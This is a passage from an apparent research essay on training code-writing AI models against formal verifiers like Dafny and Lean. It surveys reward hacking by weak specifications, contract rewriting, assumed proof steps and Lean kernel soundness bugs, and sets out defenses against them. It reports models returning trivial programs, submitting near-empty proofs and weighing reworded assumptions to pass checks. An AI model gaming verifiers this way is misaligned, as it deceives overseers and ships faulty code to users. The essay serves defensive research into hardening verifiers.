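With *p* at 10% and *q* at 0.1%, about 1% of accepted programs are wrong. On a harder task where *p* is also 0.1%, half are wrong. If the task is impossible, every accepted program is wrong. Loopholes too rare to matter on easy tasks can therefore account for most accepted programs on hard ones, where people most want help.

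### Weak specifications as a source of reward

Tan saw this happen while training a small model to write Dafny programs. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but Tan read some of the programs and found some that met their contracts without solving the tasks. One contract required only that the result not be negative, so the model wrote a program that returned zero. Another contract contained a function that computed the required answer, and the model's program called that function.

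Neither program broke a rule, and only the first would fail a user. The second gives the right answer, but the model learned little about writing algorithms from it. Tan examined the outputs for only five prompts in this way, so the study does not show what share of the reward came from such shortcuts.

Tan next had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the tasks and removed those with unfaithful, revealing or trivial specifications. This left 196 of the 677 tasks from the source used in the first experiment. In a new run on filtered tasks from several sources, the held-out reward peaked at 24.7% and ended at 9.7%. Part of the drop from the first run's 58.1% must come from the tasks being harder, since the filter also removed easy ones. Even so, the 58.1% was a poor guide to the model's skill.

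The incentive is worse when the model also writes the specification. *SpecRL* (2026) describes training in which an empty specification that verifies can score higher than a meaningful one whose proof fails. To counter this, the method gives zero reward when the model writes an empty specification, adds assumptions or changes the original code.

### Training against a frozen specification

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, tried to close the first two loopholes during training. The team, from UC Berkeley and AWS AI Labs, used open models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. In the main task, a model receives a contract and writes both the code and its proof. It has up to 20 turns to run the verifier, run the program, audit its own work and submit.

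The training environment keeps its own copy of the contract. For each submission, it extracts the contract from the model's program and compares the two clause by clause. The model can change the formatting, but the submission fails if a clause is weakened, added or missing. A second check rejects any program that adds to the task a construct that makes the verifier accept a claim without proof. Both checks examine the program, not the model's reasoning. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which penalizing reasoning that revealed cheating only taught models to hide the cheating.

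The reward also gives partial credit. Let Ω be the weighted fraction of the proof obligations that the model has discharged, from 0 to 1. The environment fixes the list of obligations in advance, so a model gains nothing by adding easy ones. The score is

The score is Ω, minus 1 if either check fails, minus 3 if the model assumed a step, and plus 2 if the program verifies and passes both checks.

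These numbers put the outcomes in a deliberate order:

| What the model does | Score |
|---|---|
| Proves the original contract in full | 2 to 3 |
| Submits an honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Changes the contract | −1 to 0 |
| Submits nothing | −1.5 |
| Assumes a step instead of proving it | −2 or lower |

With this reward, the share of tasks the 35-billion-parameter model verified rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on held-out DafnyBench tasks, and from 56.3% to 100% on SWE-Proof, whose tasks come from real Python projects. A model trained with a plain pass-or-fail reward reached only 71.0% on DafnyBench, because when every attempt in a group fails, they all earn the same score and the model learns nothing from them. The team chose the best checkpoint by its score on the same held-out tasks, so all these figures are slightly inflated.

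On DafnyBench, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit early in training, depending on model size. The rate fell to near zero for the largest model, and to 0.4% on SWE-Proof code generation. Ma and colleagues describe the early figure as the rate at which untrained models rewrite contracts, but some of the failures came from more innocent changes. In one episode, the model was supposed to add only a proof, and the audit rejected its submission because it had replaced one kind of loop with another.

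Two turns later in that episode, the model submitted an almost empty program. The verifier reported success because little was left to prove. The audit cut the reward from the full amount to −0.6, and on the next turn the model restored the original program and proved it.

In another episode, the contract required a whole number whose square lies strictly between two given numbers, which is impossible for 4 and 8. The model worked this out, assumed the step it could not prove, and said so in a comment. The verifier accepted the program, but the audit scored it −3. On the next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass. A reward based only on the verifier's acceptance would have reinforced the first shortcut even though the model had disclosed it.

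The team had to fix a loophole in the reward. In a task where models write only the proof, the reward gives credit for establishing intermediate facts from a hidden reference proof. When the team tested these facts as extra loop invariants, even empty proofs passed most of the tests, because a verifier may assume an invariant while checking that the loop preserves it. Testing each fact separately cut that pass rate by about two thirds.

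A falling audit failure rate is encouraging, but it reflects only the cheating that the audit can detect. A version of SWE-Proof in which the model also had to repair the real project provides better evidence. Tests that the model never saw graded the repair. Over that training run, the share of repairs that passed rose from 59.6% to 72.5%, while the share of verified proofs rose from 76.1% to 87.2%. The gap narrowed slightly, from 16.5 to 14.7 points, so the model was not gaining proofs at the expense of working repairs.

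The gap is still large, because the proof concerns a separate formal model of the required behavior and does not cover the repair. In a second run, without help from a specialized proof model, neither measure had a clear upward trend. One successful run on 109 test cases is weak evidence about the behavior of much larger models.

Some models do not game a formal system even when they could. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) had two models translate 303 logic problems into Lean and prove the answers. It found no systematic exploitation, and 94% to 98% of the definite answers were right. Splitting translation and proof into separate steps changed where unfaithful translations occurred but did not eliminate them. The study measured how models behave when asked to solve problems, and they may behave differently after many rounds of training that rewards acceptance by the checker.

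### Flaws in the checkers

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) traced at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to prove theorems, to a bug in Lean's software that let it report success without checking a complete proof. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) listed the assumptions behind every accepted proof in its own experiments. This audit removed four of one prover's solutions at one search budget and eight at another, but none from two other provers.

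That bug was outside the kernel, the small program that does the final check on a proof. A soundness bug in the kernel is more serious because it can produce a certified proof of "false", and so of any statement, as *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains. Between July and September 2026, Lean fixed several such bugs, most of them reported by people working with AI models. The table draws on Lean's 2026 release notes for July 22, July 28 and September 14. Nanoda is an independent kernel written in Rust.

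| Date of the fix | What went wrong | Would a separate check have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| July 22 | A hostile program running in the same process could trick the kernel | Yes; Lean's recommended tool for untrusted proofs was not affected |
| July 28 | The kernel skipped a check on some nested data types | Nanoda did not have this bug, but a proof could also exploit a different bug in nanoda |
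| September 14 | An answer could depend on the kernel's earlier answers | Yes; nanoda caught both known exploits |
| September 14 | The kernel misjudged whether something was a proposition | Nanoda accepted the false proof too; another kernel, lean4lean, probably would not |
| September 14 | A counter overflowed and corrupted memory on machines with at least 18 GB free | Yes, if the other kernel did not use Lean's runtime |

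The July 28 bug became known through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. The researcher Ramana Kumar built the proof so that Lean's kernel never inspected one part of it and nanoda wrongly accepted that part. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* reports that the proof passed a week-old version of nanoda. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model involved had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

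Flaws outside the kernel can also mislead people. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean's editor marking a tiny, meaningless proof of that theorem as correct. The security company found the fault in Lean's text handling while experimenting with GPT-5.6. SMT solvers have bugs too. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes one that could invalidate proofs about zero-knowledge programs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

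These bugs do not cast doubt on AWS's Lean proofs about Cedar. According to Lean's notes, the three flaws fixed in September need deliberately constructed input and matter for proofs from untrusted sources. Cedar's developers had no reason to construct such input. But the same kernel needs more protection if the next set of proofs comes from an AI that gains when they are accepted. AWS is closely connected to that work, since de Moura (2026) identifies himself in *The State of Lean* as both Lean's chief architect and a senior scientist at AWS.

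### Defenses and what they cover

| Defense | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A specification the author cannot edit | Weakened or narrowed contracts | Contracts that were weak to begin with |
| An audit of assumptions | Steps that the author assumed instead of proving | Tricks the audit does not recognize; flaws in the kernel |
| A second, independent checker | Flaws in only one checker | Shared flaws; a proof that exploits a different flaw in each |
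| Human review of a short specification | Missing or wrong requirements | Whatever the reviewers overlook |

Comparator, the tool Lean recommends for untrusted proofs, combines the first three. As Lean describes it, the reviewer supplies the theorem and a list of permitted axioms, and can switch on nanoda as a second kernel. The sample configuration leaves nanoda off, which seems a poor default when the author could gain from a false proof. According to Lean's notes, some of the recent bugs affected Comparator unless users also ran an external checker.

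A list of permitted axioms is safer than a list of forbidden constructs. Ma and colleagues concede that their check for assumed steps would miss any trick not on its list of forbidden constructs. A list of permitted axioms rejects any axiom not on it, just as Cedar denies a request that no policy permits. Neither list protects against a bug in the kernel.

A second checker gives less protection against an author that optimizes against it than against random errors. Two checkers with unrelated flaws would rarely both accept a random faulty proof, but an optimizing author can search for one that passes both. The Collatz case shows that such a proof can exist even when the two bugs are unrelated. More kernels make it harder to find, and Lean hosts a public collection of them because disagreements between kernels expose bugs. A checker that has itself been proved correct, such as Candle, which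 Kumar co-wrote, would help more.

People still have to check that the specification is right. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) recommends that a human review what the verifier is asked to check and leave checking the answer to the verifier. The mathematician Terence Tao likewise warns that an accepted Lean proof may be worthless because of extra axioms or a subtle error in the theorem statement, especially if AI wrote that statement. Human review is practical only while specifications are short. In Ma and colleagues' data, the median specification is 16 lines for DafnyBench's mostly textbook programs and 117 for changes to real projects. The text that people have to trust for the Signal proof is far longer.

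Developers can also attack the checker before a model does. Before training starts, *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) runs many test cases through the program that computes the reward, looking for wrong answers that earn a reward. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) uses loopholes that agents have found to repair the checker, confirms that honest work can still pass, and then tests the repair against stronger agents. That last step is important because a checker that withstands today's model may not withstand a later one.

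### Does the checker help more than it harms?

A confident explanation can persuade a human reviewer, and models can learn to write answers that another model scores highly. Neither works on a sound proof checker, and this advantage grows as models become more persuasive. A model trained against such a checker can then pass only by doing correct work or by exploiting whatever the checker does not cover, so training reinforces both.

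*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug? A wager* records Max's $256 bet that within a year someone will publish an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator and takes experts at least 48 hours to recognize as flawed. He argues that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat, and that Lean is an attractive place to train them. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company found Lean bugs by looking for them or because a model exploited them during training.

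Thomas, who writes software that extends Lean, also expects AI to find more bugs and to cheat. He bets that experts will notice the cheating quickly, because exploits are brittle. For instance, Lean rejects the malformed definition from the Collatz proof when someone rewrites it as ordinary Lean source. An exported proof is also an inert file, so experts can safely examine it with as many tools as they like. Thomas admits that his argument hardly applies to misleading theorem statements.

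Thomas's argument is persuasive for a famous theorem, which experts will study closely. It is weaker for the thousands of routine programs that a company might accept in a week, because nobody would spend an hour on any one proof. For those programs, omissions in the specification seem more dangerous than a bug in the checker's kernel, since a model needs no technical ingenuity to exploit them.

The danger also depends on what the model is allowed to write. Claude proved that unmodified open-source libraries do not crash, which is a weak property, but it could not exploit that weakness because people had already written the code. A model that also writes the code could exploit the weakness.

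An experiment could show which effect is stronger. Researchers would take tasks with complete specifications, delete known clauses from some of the specifications, and train copies of a model against the incomplete versions. They would train other copies against ordinary tests, a reviewing model, or the complete specifications. They would then grade every program against a complete specification, which had no influence on the first group's training, and compare the share of accepted programs that are correct in each group.

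Suppose the verifier accepts 30% of programs before training, and 27% of all programs are both accepted and correct. After training, it accepts 80%. If 76% of all programs are now accepted and correct, the share of accepted programs that are correct has risen from 90% to 95%, and training against the verifier has mostly taught the model to write correct programs. If only 48% are accepted and correct, the share has fallen to 60%. The model would still be writing more correct programs than before, but a company that deployed everything the verifier accepted would be running far more faulty ones.

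*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model against deliberately weakened verifiers while an exact verifier scored every output. In every repetition, the model trained against one weakened verifier ended up with a lower true score than a model trained against the exact one, and the difference was usually statistically significant. Training against a second weakened verifier did even more damage. The study shows that training pushes a model to exploit a verifier's omissions, at least when the model is small. Researchers have yet to compare verifiers with tests and human reviewers in this way on large models that write verified code, where the omissions would be subtler and the models better at finding them.
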